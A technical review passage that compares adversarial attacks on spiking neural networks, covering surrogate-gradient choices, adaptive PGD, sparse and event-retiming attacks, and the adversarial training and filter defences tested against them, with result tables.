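Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, tried to use both kinds of information. Their method, HART, runs the network normally in the forward pass. In the backward pass it cuts the links from each time step to the next, and averages the gradient over time before handing it to the layer below:

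$$\overline{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_l}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_l[t]}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\max\big(\gamma-|u_l[t]-V_{\text{th}}|,\,0\big).$$

The attacker tunes the width $\gamma$ of the triangular surrogate. A wide triangle gives most neurons similar surrogate values, so the gradient mainly reflects their firing rates. A narrow triangle gives nonzero values only when a neuron is close to spiking, which preserves more of the timing. Every time step receives the same gradient from the layer above, so the software can add up the surrogate values during the forward pass and run the backward pass once instead of $T$ times.

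The table shows success rates for PGD at 8/255 against VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR10-DVS, Hao and colleagues evidently count success only among the 760 recordings that the network had classified correctly, because their percentages correspond to whole numbers of those recordings. The conversion in the last column is based on this reading.

| Gradient | ASR, undefended | ASR, adversarially trained | Robust accuracy, adversarially trained |
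|---|---|---|---|
| Weights copied into an ordinary network | 55.29% | 20.77% | 71.3% |
| BPTR | 99.45% | 61.45% | 34.7% |
| RGA | 99.97% | 74.42% | 23.0% |
| Training surrogate | 99.94% | 78.55% | 19.3% |
| HART | 99.98% | 83.54% | 14.8% |

On the undefended network, every method except copying the weights succeeds more than 99% of the time. Differences among the others appear only after adversarial training, so comparing gradients on undefended networks would give little reason to choose carefully.

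### Fitting the surrogate to the network

Lun and colleagues set the width of the surrogate from the network's own behaviour. If the potentials in a layer vary widely, even a neuron far from its threshold might cross it, so the surrogate should be wide. Their potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG) is a bell curve whose width is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the membrane potentials:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{(u-V_{\text{th}}-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad b = 0.5\,\sigma.$$

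Most neurons sit below their thresholds. Without the shift $b$ to correct for this, nearly all of the gradient would come from neurons that the attack could make spike rather than neurons it could silence.

PDSG was the most effective of the four gradient methods on a ResNet-18 that the team had adversarially trained at 2/255, which had 90.65% clean accuracy. PGD at 8/255 succeeded on 28.23% of images with the training surrogate, 46.50% with RGA, 59.56% with HART and 62.16% with PDSG. When success is counted among correctly classified images, robust accuracy is 65% with the training surrogate but 34% with PDSG. RGA was much more effective than the training surrogate here but less effective on Hao and colleagues' adversarially trained network, so its advantage doesn't reliably carry over to other networks.

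A better surrogate still describes infinitely small changes, while an attack on a binary grid has to flip whole cells. Lun and colleagues' sparse dynamic attack (SDA) uses gradients only to draw up a shortlist:

1. Compute the gradient of the correct class's lead over its closest rival, using PDSG.
2. Keep the cells where a flip should reduce the lead, and shortlist those with the largest gradients. The shortlist starts at ten cells and grows by ten at each iteration.
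3. Flip each shortlisted cell separately and run the network to see what happens to the lead.
4. Keep the flips that really reduce it, and repeat until the network makes a mistake.
5. Undo flips, starting with those that had the least effect, as long as the network still gets the wrong answer. A binary search finds the stopping point quickly.

The third step uses the network's real spikes, so it doesn't depend on a surrogate. The table compares SDA with SpikeFool on 100 correctly classified recordings from each dataset, with no limit on the number of changes.

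| Dataset | SpikeFool, success rate | SpikeFool, median changes | SDA, success rate | SDA, median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 97% | 356 | 100% | 171 |
| DVS Gesture | 69% | 1,908 | 100% | 769.5 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 100% | 491 | 100% | 303 |

On gestures, SDA fooled the same network more often than SpikeFool did, with about 60% fewer changes. Büchel and colleagues judged their TRADES networks by the number of changes SpikeFool needed, which can evidently be well above the minimum. Running SDA on networks with and without TRADES training would show how much of the threefold increase they reported in that number is real.

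### A separate sharpness for every neuron

PDSG takes its width from a whole batch of inputs. For their adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG), Wang and colleagues instead calculate a separate sharpness for each neuron at each time step for each input.

They first define a measure of vanishing. For a neuron at distance $d$ from its threshold, it is the share of the surrogate's total area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does:

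$$G(d) = \int_{-d}^{d} g(x)\,dx.$$

This measure runs from 0 for a neuron at the threshold towards 1 for a neuron whose gradient has vanished. With the arctangent surrogate at a sharpness of 2, a neuron one unit from the threshold has a value of 0.80. The true derivative of the spike function would give 1 at every distance above zero.

The sharper the surrogate, the more closely it follows the real spike function, so Wang and colleagues look for the greatest sharpness that keeps the average vanishing below a chosen limit $A$. The surrogate never rises with distance, so $G$ climbs steeply at first and then levels off. For a curve of that shape, the average of $G$ can't exceed $G$ at the average distance. It is therefore enough to set

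$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{\mathbb{E}[d]}, \qquad \omega = \frac{2}{\pi}\tan\left(\frac{\pi A}{2}\right),$$

where the second formula is for the arctangent surrogate. With $A = 0.87$, $\omega$ is about 3.07.

A neuron's distance changes as the attack alters the input, so ASSG keeps a running average $M$ of the distance and another, $D$, of how far the distance strays from $M$. After each attack step it updates

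$$M \leftarrow 0.9M + 0.1d, \qquad D \leftarrow 0.9D + 0.1\,|d-M|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\omega}{M+1.5D}.$$

The second average makes the surrogate a little wider for neurons whose potentials fluctuate. The next table shows the gradient that a neuron passes on if its potential stays a constant distance from its threshold.

| Distance | Triangle used in training | Arctangent, sharpness 2 | ASSG, $A=0.87$ | Sharpness chosen by ASSG |
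|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 30.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.092 | 0.063 | 3.07 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 1.02 |

ASSG spreads the gradient more evenly across neurons than the fixed arctangent does. In the table, the nearest neuron's gradient is 30 times that of the farthest with ASSG, compared with 82 times with the fixed arctangent. ASSG gives the neuron at distance 1 a smaller gradient than the fixed arctangent does.

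The theorem limits how much the gradient vanishes at each neuron on average. It doesn't show that the resulting input gradient points in the right direction, so the case for ASSG depends on experiments.

### Adaptive steps

The team also changed how the attack uses its gradients. Ordinary PGD moves every input value by the same amount, whether its gradient has kept the same sign for ten steps or flipped at every one. Stable adaptive PGD (SA-PGD) keeps a running total $m$ of the normalised gradient and another, $v$, of its square. With $\eta$ for the current step size, it then moves each value by

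$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\xi}\,\eta,\;-\eta,\;+\eta\right)$$

and projects the result back into the permitted region. The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. If a gradient keeps its size but flips sign at every step, its contributions to $m$ partly cancel while those to $v$ add up. With the team's settings, such a value soon moves a third as far, before clipping, as one with a steady gradient.

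The rule resembles Adam, a standard method for training networks, except for the clipping. In the team's comparison, an attack based on Adam without the clipping beat AutoPGD with few iterations but did worse than it with more. SA-PGD did best at every number of iterations.

### What the success rate counts

Wang and colleagues report success rates without defining them, and the usual definition doesn't fit. Their network with plain adversarial training correctly classifies 79.7% of CIFAR10-DVS, or 797 of 1,000 test recordings. A success rate of 49.10% would be 391.3 of those 797, which is impossible, but it is exactly 491 of 1,000. All their percentages for this dataset are multiples of 0.1. The rates must therefore count every wrong answer under attack, including errors that the network already made on clean inputs, and

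$$\text{robust accuracy} = 100\% - \text{ASR}.$$

*Boosting the Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off of SNNs by Robust Temporal Self-Ensemble*, a companion paper by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, supports this reading. It reports robust accuracies directly for networks of the same design, trained by the same methods. Their TRADES network kept 34.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of AutoPGD. The CVPR paper reports a success rate of 66.27% with 100 steps. Subtracting that from 100% gives a robust accuracy of 33.73%, close to the companion paper's figure, while the usual definition of success rate gives 27.3%.

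For the CIFAR10-DVS network, the usual formula would give a robust accuracy of 40.6% instead of 50.9%. The attack's success rate would be about 36% if it were calculated only over recordings that the network had classified correctly.

### Four kinds of adversarial training

The team trained networks with plain adversarial training, with SNN-RAT's weight constraint, with Liu and colleagues' sparse-gradient penalty and with TRADES. Training used five-step PGD at 8/255, a larger budget than the 2/255 used in most earlier work. The test used the same budget but 100 steps. The table gives robust accuracy, calculated from the attack success rates.

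| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoPGD, training surrogate | SA-PGD with ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 78.69% | 24.62% | 11.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight constraint | 80.03% | 29.19% | 13.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparse gradients | 77.93% | 39.18% | 23.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 81.06% | 33.73% | 20.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 51.90% | 11.78% | 6.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | Weight constraint | 55.38% | 16.67% | 10.36% |
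| CIFAR-100 | Sparse gradients | 52.11% | 17.16% | 12.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 57.08% | 15.73% | 10.78% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Plain | 79.70% | 63.90% | 50.90% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Weight constraint | 82.50% | 64.80% | 55.40% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Sparse gradients | 79.40% | 63.70% | 56.40% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | TRADES | 76.60% | 65.80% | 63.20% |

For plain training, the attack's success rate rose from 75.38% to 88.44% on CIFAR-10 and from 36.10% to 49.10% on CIFAR10-DVS. On CIFAR-10, all four networks lost between 13 and 16 points of robust accuracy, which for two of them was about half of what they had before. The sparse-gradient penalty had seemed the defence most likely to owe its results to masked gradients, and it lost the most points, but it still ranked first, with TRADES second.

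On CIFAR10-DVS, all four methods scored within about two points of one another on the old test. Under the new attack, their scores spread over 12 points and TRADES was clearly ahead, though it had the lowest clean accuracy. Its score fell only 2.6 points between the two tests. TRADES may be more robust on this dataset, or the new attack may be worse at finding adversarial examples for its networks. A gradient-free attack on the same networks would help show which explanation is right.

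Both parts of the attack contributed, but SA-PGD's better steps seem to help only when the gradients are accurate enough. On the plainly trained CIFAR-10 network, replacing AutoPGD with SA-PGD barely changed the success rate while the attack still used the training surrogate (75.38% and 75.11%). ASSG alone raised the rate to 84.06%, and SA-PGD then added another 4.4 points.

Much of the gain is possible without a separate sharpness for each neuron. When the team searched for the best single sharpness and used it everywhere, the arctangent surrogate with SA-PGD reached an attack success rate of 84.04%, compared with 75.11% for the training surrogate and 88.44% for ASSG. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from changing and tuning an ordinary surrogate, which any tester could do. The choice of surrogate shape matters less with adaptation. Success rates ranged from 77.90% to 84.04%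 across five tuned fixed surrogates, but only from 86.82% to 89.53% across their adaptive versions.

RGA and PDSG did worse than the training surrogate on the photographs, with success rates of 63.94% and 69.31% under AutoPGD on the same CIFAR-10 network. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original papers overrated both methods by running only ten attack steps, which favours gradients that raise the loss quickly at the start. The type of neuron doesn't explain the difference, because the methods ranked in the same order on the leaky neuron variant used in those papers. Wang and colleagues kept the original settings for both methods but chose the best of nine values of $A$ for their own, so the comparison somewhat favours ASSG. An attacker can tune in the same way, though, so the lower accuracy is still a valid upper limit on robustness.

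### Other neurons, depths and input codings

The next table shows the robust accuracy of other CIFAR-10 networks after plain adversarial training. All the attacks use SA-PGD, so they differ only in their gradients. Unless otherwise noted in the first column, the networks have 19 layers, leaky neurons, direct coding and four time steps.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Training surrogate | HART | ASSG |
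|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.69% | 24.89% | 20.51% | 11.56% |
| Neurons without leak | 77.21% | 23.46% | 34.78% | 9.53% |
| Parallel spiking neurons | 77.37% | 21.38% | 56.57% | 1.44% |
| 43 layers | 74.80% | 28.24% | 22.59% | 8.57% |
| Eight time steps | 78.98% | 29.80% | 26.72% | 20.26% |
| Poisson coding | 71.81% | 39.36% | 36.40% | 37.16% |

Parallel spiking neurons have no reset, and their thresholds are learned separately for each time step. The potential at each step is a learned mixture of the inputs at all the steps, so a chip can compute all the steps at once. HART's success rate on this network was about 43%, and roughly half of that came from errors the network made without any attack. ASSG's success rate was 98.56%. Judged by HART alone, this almost defenceless network would have seemed the most robust in the table. HART probably failed here because it was designed around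 neurons that pass their potential from step to step.

With the training surrogate, the figure was 21%, which suggested less robustness but still made the parallel neurons look nearly as robust as the standard ones. The network had received the same adversarial training as the others. It may have learned to make the training attack's gradients ineffective instead of learning to resist the attack itself, as Özdenizci and Legenstein feared.

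Depth has a similar but smaller effect. When the attack uses the training surrogate, robust accuracy rises from 24.89% at 19 layers to 28.24% at 43, but with ASSG the deeper network is less robust. Vanishing gradients would produce this pattern, since each extra layer multiplies the gradient by another factor.

Doubling the number of time steps seems to help even against ASSG. The gain might be real, but a longer chain of steps may also be harder for an attack to search. Lun and colleagues found that the success rate of attacks on their networks didn't depend on the number of steps.

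With Poisson coding, HART was slightly ahead of ASSG on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The Poisson network also has by far the highest robust accuracy in the table, but the attack on it was weaker, running for 50 steps instead of 100 and averaging the gradient over ten random draws. Ten draws may be far too few, since Tramèr and colleagues needed 20,000 random points to break one defence with uninformative gradients.

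### Still rising after 1,000 steps

Even the lower figures are upper limits. The main results from Wang and colleagues stop at 100 steps, but with ASSG, the success rate was still rising slowly after 1,000 steps for every attack method they tried, and the loss only began to level off at about that point. They also left the weight on $D$ at 1.5. Raising it to 3.5 made the attack slightly stronger, increasing the success rate by 0.2 to 1.0 points on the eight networks trained on photographs.

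On these networks, the loss levelled off early when attacks used the training surrogate, while attacks using ASSG kept finding inputs with higher loss. So although testers in image classification usually take a plateau as a sign that an attack has done as much as it can, Kundu and colleagues' observation that PGD stopped improving after about 40 steps is weak evidence that HIRE-SNN's gradients were sound.

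Running more steps is practical in a test. Wang and colleagues report that 100 steps on 256 CIFAR-10 images take 15.4 seconds with ASSG and 11.3 seconds with the training surrogate on one A100 graphics processor. ASSG also needs about 43% more memory. At ASSG's speed, 1,000 steps on the full test set of 10,000 images would take under two hours.

### What 8/255 means for an event frame

On CIFAR10-DVS, the budget of 8/255 has the same problem as in Liu and colleagues' test on event frames. If the frames hold event counts, no real recording could contain such small changes, and rounding to whole events would undo the attack. The attack could add or remove a whole event only if the frames had first been divided by 32 or more.

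Lun and colleagues apply the same kind of budget to integer frames, noting that some chips, such as Tianjic and Loihi 2, accept multi-bit inputs. Inputs from an event camera are still whole numbers on those chips. Most neuromorphic chips accept only binary spikes. For these, Lun and colleagues use SDA and count flipped cells. SDA fooled an undefended CIFAR10-DVS network on 82% of recordings with fewer than 800 flips, about 0.24% of the cells.

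The CIFAR10-DVS results therefore show that attacks using more accurate gradients cause more errors in networks with event-based input too. Whether an adversarially trained network would still classify 51% to 63% of recordings correctly if someone tampered with the events remains untested by these results.

### Better attacks in training, or different networks

Adversarial training for spiking networks typically uses five to ten PGD steps with the training surrogate. Wang and colleagues show how many adversarial examples this search misses, and they call for more reliable ways to solve the inner maximisation so that networks learn from attacks closer to the worst case.

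The companion paper, by the same five researchers, is referring to a larger perturbation budget when it states that "simply increasing attack strength is insufficient". Raising the budget from the usual 2/255 or 4/255 can make a network more robust, but it substantially lowers clean accuracy. The paper doesn't rule out a search with better gradients at the same budget, though its wording seems to.

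Wang and colleagues propose a new training loss, the temporal self-ensemble. On CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training gave 51.82% clean accuracy and 13.08% under the strongest attack they tried. Combining their loss with the sparse-gradient penalty gave 58.10% and 19.95% at the same training budget, so changing the loss can improve both figures. However, they computed their white-box attacks with surrogate gradients and RGA. The CVPR retest, which didn't include the self-ensemble, lowered the measured accuracy under attack of comparable CIFAR-100 networks by about five points. The combined method leads the sparse-gradient penalty with plain adversarial training by only 1.4 points, which is too small a difference to trust given that much uncertainty.

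Other researchers would rather change the network itself. The RGA paper concludes that rate-coded networks of leaky neurons aren't secure, and calls for training methods for more complex neurons and other ways of coding information. However, the parallel spiking neuron is more complex than the leaky neuron and did far worse. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) suggests designing networks around the sparsity of their gradients. It also acknowledges that ordinary white-box attacks stop working when gradients are extremely sparse, and calls for stronger attacks.

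Retesting matters most for defences that act on the membrane potential. Threshold guarding, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, cuts the number of neurons near their thresholds by 40%. *MPD-SGR* (2025) reduces the share of potentials that fall where the surrogate gradient is nonzero. Either change can leave an attack that uses a fixed surrogate with too little gradient to work. ASSG would widen the surrogate for neurons that had moved away from their thresholds, so it could help to distinguish real robustness from an attack's failure to find adversarial examples that exist.

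In tests by Liu and colleagues, training with five PGD steps beat SNN-RAT's single step, which is some evidence that stronger training attacks help. But when Yu and colleagues trained networks on their own very destructive timing attack, clean accuracy on binary grids fell to between 23% and 48%, and robustness stayed weak.

Computing time is another obstacle. At the speeds that Wang and colleagues measured, a five-step ASSG attack on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would add about four hours to 100 epochs of training. A 100-step attack would add three and a half days and still stop well before the loss levels off. Tuning a single fixed sharpness adds almost no computation to each step and gave most of the improvement in the tests, so it would be the obvious thing to try first. Wang and colleagues don't report training a network with either kind of improved gradient. To settle the question,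 someone would have to train the same network with the old and the new gradients at the same budget, then compare clean accuracy and accuracy under an attack that neither network had trained on.

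## Attacks that change only the timing of events

An attacker can change what a spiking network does by changing only when events arrive, without adding or removing any. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 1 might keep half of its potential from one step to the next and receive two inputs of 0.7. If the inputs arrive at steps 1 and 2, the potential goes from 0.7 to 1.05, and the neuron spikes. If they arrive at steps 1 and 3, the potential goes from 0.7 to 0.35 to 0.875, and the neuron stays silent.

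Lee and Myung had already shifted timestamps to fool an ordinary network when Yu and colleagues presented a timing attack on spiking networks at ICLR in 2026. Yu and colleagues also trained networks to resist the attack. Training on binary grids reduced clean accuracy by between half and three quarters and left accuracy under strong attacks near chance. Training on integer grids reduced clean accuracy less, but it helped only against the larger attacks.

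### Three budgets and one rule

The attack works on an event grid with ten time bins. It takes the contents of an occupied cell and moves them to another bin at the same pixel and polarity. If $\delta_i$ is the number of bins by which the contents of cell $i$ move, the attacker has one of three budgets:

$$\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon, \qquad \sum_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon, \qquad \#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\}\le\varepsilon.$$

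From left to right, these limit the jitter of any one cell, the total shift, and the number of moves. For example, moving the contents of one cell by three bins and those of two others by one bin each gives a jitter of 3, a total shift of 5, and three moves.

A bin's contents can move only into an empty bin. Otherwise, two spikes on a binary grid could land in the same bin and merge into one. The rule ensures that every pixel keeps the same set of values, in a different order.

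The budgets differ greatly in size. The percentages that Yu and colleagues give imply that an average gesture recording has about 163,000 occupied cells, roughly half of the grid. A budget of 4,000 moves affects only a small share of them, whereas a jitter budget of one bin lets the attacker move the contents of every cell that has an empty bin next to it.

Yu and colleagues argue that the attack is realistic because it stays within the sensor's timing uncertainty, but this is hard to accept for gestures, which last about six seconds. If the ten bins cover a whole gesture, each is about 0.6 seconds long, while the camera's timestamps are in microseconds. A tiny shift can move an event near a boundary into the next bin, but moving everything in a cell there will usually take a few hundred milliseconds. On N-MNIST, where a bin lasts 30 milliseconds, the shifts are smaller but still far larger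 than the timestamp resolution.

They also say, incorrectly, that the attack leaves frame-wise statistics unchanged. Every move shifts events from one frame to another, so only each pixel's totals over the whole recording stay the same.

### Searching among whole moves

An event is either moved in time or left where it is, so the choice has no gradient of its own. Yu and colleagues therefore keep two versions of the attacked grid.

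1. Give every occupied cell a score for each bin that its contents could move to, and turn the scores into probabilities $\pi$.
2. Build a soft grid, which spreads each cell's contents over the possible bins in proportion to the probabilities.
3. Build a strict grid. Sort all the possible moves by probability and carry them out in that order, skipping any move into an occupied bin, until the budget runs out.
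4. Run the network on the strict grid, but compute the gradient through the soft one.
5. Adjust every score by a fixed step according to the sign of its gradient, and repeat.

For one pixel and polarity, the soft grid is

$$\tilde{x}[t] = \sum_s \pi[s,t]\,x[s].$$

If a spike in bin 3 has a 0.6 probability of moving to bin 4, 0.3 of staying in bin 3 and 0.1 of moving to bin 2, the soft grid contains those fractions of a spike in the three bins. The strict grid contains one whole spike, which goes in bin 4 if that bin is free and the budget allows the move.

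The attack runs for 20 rounds under a jitter budget and 40 under the others. Its objective has separate penalties for soft grids that crowd several spikes into one bin and for those that exceed the budget, so that the strict grid doesn't discard most of what the search has found.

With a total-shift budget of 16,000 on integer gesture grids, the attack fooled a spiking VGG network on 79.1% of recordings. The success rate fell to 61.5% when the network received the soft grid during the search, and to 42.4% without the budget penalty. Yu and colleagues don't claim that their search finds the best possible set of moves.

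### Undefended networks

The table gives attack success rates on binary grids. The small and large total-shift budgets are 500 and 1,000 on N-MNIST and 2,000 and 8,000 on DVS Gesture. The move budgets are 200 and 400 on N-MNIST and 1,000 and 4,000 on DVS Gesture. SpikingResformer is a spiking transformer.

| Dataset | Network | Jitter of one bin | Total shift, small | Total shift, large | Moves, small | Moves, large |
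|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | ConvNet | 100% | 58.9% | 100% | 13.0% | 98.5% |
| N-MNIST | ResNet-18 | 100% | 69.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 100% |
| N-MNIST | VGG | 98.9% | 26.4% | 94.7% | 18.3% | 99.8% |
| DVS Gesture | ResNet-18 | 98.9% | 52.6% | 99.6% | 27.7% | 98.5% |
| DVS Gesture | VGG | 96.4% | 53.3% | 98.5% | 55.8% | 98.9% |
| DVS Gesture | SpikingResformer | 92.1% | 64.4% | 98.4% | 43.8% | 99.2% |

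The N-MNIST results are striking because recognizing the digits hardly requires timing. Büchel and colleagues reached 85% accuracy with recordings summed over time, and an attack that preserves each pixel's total number of events cannot change those sums. The networks in the table have evidently learned to depend on timing anyway.

The gesture networks may have a similar weakness. In the altered recordings that Yu and colleagues examined, the main hand and arm movements stayed largely intact, and many of the timing shifts affected background events. The attack also tended to delay ON events and shift OFF events earlier.

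At the same nominal budget, retiming can be as effective as attacks that add and delete events. With 4,000 changes per gesture recording, it fooled the spiking VGG 98.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% for Lun and colleagues' sparse dynamic attack (SDA) and 25.5% for SpikeFool. But each move counts as one change even though it alters two cells, so it is fairer to compare 2,000 moves with 4,000 flipped cells. With 2,000 moves, retiming fooled the VGG on 87.2% of recordings, compared with SDA's 85.0%, but it fooled ResNet-18 on only 67.9%, compared with SDA's 91.2%.

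The same comparison shows that SpikeFool's search misses many successful attacks. Any set of 2,000 moves is also a set of at most 4,000 flips, so a successful attack within SpikeFool's limits existed for at least 87.2% of the recordings, but SpikeFool found one for only 25.5%.

The attacker doesn't always need access to the network being attacked. Recordings altered with 4,000 moves to fool the VGG also fooled ResNet-18 on 81.0% of binary grids and SpikingResformer on 55.4%. On integer grids, the rates were 43.2% and 16.4%.

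The number of bins also affects the results. On binary grids with 40 bins instead of ten, a total shift of 8,000 fooled the VGG only 29.1% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean finer bins make a network safer, because each step covers a quarter as much time and there are more occupied cells to move. Under a jitter budget of one bin, the attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time with 20 bins.

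### Training on retimed recordings

Yu and colleagues adversarially trained the spiking VGG on DVS Gesture separately with each kind of budget: a jitter of one bin, a total shift of 8,000, and 4,000 moves. The training loss uses only retimed recordings. Because building the strict grid is slow, the training attack searches with the soft grid and builds the strict one only at the end. Searching with the soft grid alone was clearly weaker in tests on undefended networks, so the defended networks were trained on a weaker attack than the one later used to test them.

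The next table compares robust accuracy with and without training. The figures for undefended networks are converted from success rates.

| Grid | Training budget | Clean | Jitter of one bin | Total shift 2,000 | Total shift 8,000 | 1,000 moves | 4,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | None | 95.1% | 3.4% | 44.4% | 1.4% | 42.1% | 1.0% |
| Binary | Jitter | 22.9% | 9.7% | 15.6% | 9.0% | 19.5% | 10.4% |
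| Binary | Total shift | 48.3% | 9.4% | 18.1% | 6.3% | 27.8% | 6.3% |
| Binary | Moves | 22.6% | 5.9% | 11.1% | 4.2% | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| Integer | None | 94.8% | 32.3% | 80.9% | 42.7% | 74.3% | 30.9% |
| Integer | Jitter | 52.1% | 27.1% | 44.8% | 34.7% | 46.9% | 39.2% |
| Integer | Total shift | 68.8% | 40.6% | 64.6% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 55.6% |
| Integer | Moves | 72.2% | 41.0% | 67.0% | 51.4% | 70.5% | 51.4% |

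Adversarial training failed on binary grids. Under the strong attacks, none of the networks does meaningfully better than a classifier that always gives the same answer, which is correct about 9% of the time. Under the weaker attacks, the trained networks do much worse than the undefended one. With a total shift of 2,000, the undefended network still classifies 44.4% of recordings correctly, compared with 18.1% for the best trained network.

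Yu and colleagues attribute this to an attack so destructive that the network can't learn from the altered recordings. Their choice of budgets may also have contributed. They trained against the largest total shift and the largest number of moves in the table, and even the smallest jitter budget lets a great many cells change at once. Training against a total shift of 2,000, or starting with a small budget and raising it gradually, might have done less harm.

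On integer grids, adversarial training improves accuracy only when the attacker can shift events by a large total amount. Training against a total shift of 8,000 raises accuracy under an attack of that size from about 43% to 54.5%, or 34 more correct recordings out of 288. The same training lowers accuracy from about 81% to 65% at a total shift of 2,000, and from 64.6% to 61.8% at 4,000.

Even at 8,000, the trained network is more accurate overall only if more than about 69 per cent of the recordings come from the attacker. If a share $q$ comes from the attacker and the rest are clean, the undefended network has an accuracy of $94.8 - 52.1q$ per cent and the trained one $68.8 - 14.2q$ per cent, and the two are equal when $q$ is about 0.69. An owner who cares mainly about the worst case could still prefer the trained network.

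The integer results are probably too favourable as well. The accuracy of the network trained on total shift rose from 40.6% to 41.0% to 43.4% as the jitter budget increased from one bin to two and then three. As in Lee and Myung's results, this suggests that the attack missed adversarial examples at the larger budgets. The true accuracy at a jitter of three bins is at most 40.6%.

### Other kinds of adversarial training

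Ordinary adversarial training, which changes values instead of timing, gave little protection against retiming. Yu and colleagues trained six networks this way on integer gesture grids, using PGD under an L-infinity budget, attacks that flip cells, and PGD under an L1 budget. They ran nine timing attacks on each network, three for each kind of timing budget. They also trained two networks on all three timing budgets together, using either the average or the largest of the three losses. The table shows averages over the nine attacks and includes the undefended network for comparison.

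| Training | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 51.3% | 46.1% |
| L-infinity PGD, budget 0.5 | 64.2% | 30.7% | 44.5% |
| L-infinity PGD, budget 0.4 | 71.9% | 35.1% | 46.7% |
| Cell flips, setting 0.32 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 48.7% |
| Cell flips, setting 0.45 | 74.3% | 35.5% | 48.0% |
| L1 PGD, budget 10,000 | 69.1% | 36.7% | 43.7% |
| L1 PGD, budget 14,000 | 67.0% | 35.5% | 43.2% |
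| Timing, jitter of one bin | 52.1% | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| Timing, total shift 8,000 | 68.8% | 20.1% | 54.9% |
| Timing, 4,000 moves | 72.2% | 25.9% | 53.5% |
| Timing, average of the three | 37.5% | 21.3% | 29.5% |
| Timing, largest of the three | 16.0% | 27.8% | 11.5% |

The six networks trained on changed values classify between 43% and 49% of attacked recordings correctly, close to the undefended network's 46%, even though attacks have a lower success rate after every kind of training. The last row is the most extreme case, with a network that is barely better than guessing even though the success rate against it is little more than half that against the undefended network.

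Training on total shift or on the number of moves gains an average of 7 to 9 points over the undefended network on this set of attacks. That average depends on the budgets included, and adding more small ones would favour the undefended network. Yu and colleagues tested these networks only with timing attacks, so their resistance to added and deleted events is unknown.

The mixed budgets failed, in contrast to work on photographs, where researchers have combined several kinds of perturbation in one training loss. Yu and colleagues suggest that the strongest of the three attacks dominates the loss, so the network trains on overly aggressive changes.

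TRADES did better than plain adversarial training on binary grids, but still poorly. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a training jitter of one bin, its clean accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 22.9% for plain adversarial training at the same budget. Its robust accuracy was 13.9% under a jitter of one bin, 15.3% under a total shift of 4,000 and 19.1% under 2,000 moves. The corresponding figures were 9.7%, 12.5% and 16.7% for plain adversarial training, and 3.4%, 9.7% and 12.2% for the undefended network. Compared with no defence, TRADES gained 6 to 11 percentage points under attack and lost over 40 on clean recordings. With a weight of 6, its clean accuracy was between 12% and 22%.

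With a penalty weight of only 0.01, TRADES gave a clean accuracy between 46% and 53%. This is puzzling because the method approaches ordinary training as the weight approaches zero, and ordinary training gives 95%. Büchel and colleagues also saw no loss at that weight on a similar task. A penalty that small seems unlikely to lower accuracy by over 40 points by itself. The training schedule may have been too short, or the network's normalisation layers may have worked poorly on a mixture of clean and retimed recordings. If so, the same problem could explain some of the loss under plain adversarial training, and a better training recipe could recover it.

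### Filters against retiming

Yu and colleagues also put three simple filters in front of the undefended VGG on binary gesture grids. A refractory filter drops an event if the same pixel was active shortly before. Temporal smoothing replaces each bin with the average of itself and its two neighbours in time, and spatial smoothing averages over three-by-three pixel blocks.

A setting between 0 and 1 controls how often each filter acts. At moderate settings, the filters greatly lowered clean accuracy but hardly impeded the attack. With the refractory filter at 0.2, clean accuracy was 49.0%, and 4,000 moves still fooled the network on 87.2% of the recordings it had classified correctly. The same filters weakened SDA more. Temporal smoothing at 0.1 cut SDA's success rate from 100% to 35.5%, but retiming still succeeded 97.1% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that simple filters can't stop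 retiming without ruining clean accuracy.

The results at moderate settings are hard to interpret. The temporal smoothing setting is described as the probability that a whole recording is filtered. At 0.6, clean accuracy should then be about 72%, between the 95.1% for unfiltered recordings and the 56.3% for fully filtered ones, but the reported figure is 49.7%, lower than both. The results for full-strength filters are easier to use because those filters involve no randomness. The table compares their robust accuracy with that of the adversarially trained network that did best under the strong attacks.

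| Defence on binary grids | Clean | Jitter of one bin | Total shift 8,000 | 4,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Refractory filter | 16.0% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| Temporal smoothing | 56.3% | 21.5% | 34.8% | 17.7% |
| Spatial smoothing | 22.9% | 21.6% | 21.9% | 22.2% |
| Adversarial training, jitter of one bin | 22.9% | 9.7% | 9.0% | 10.4% |

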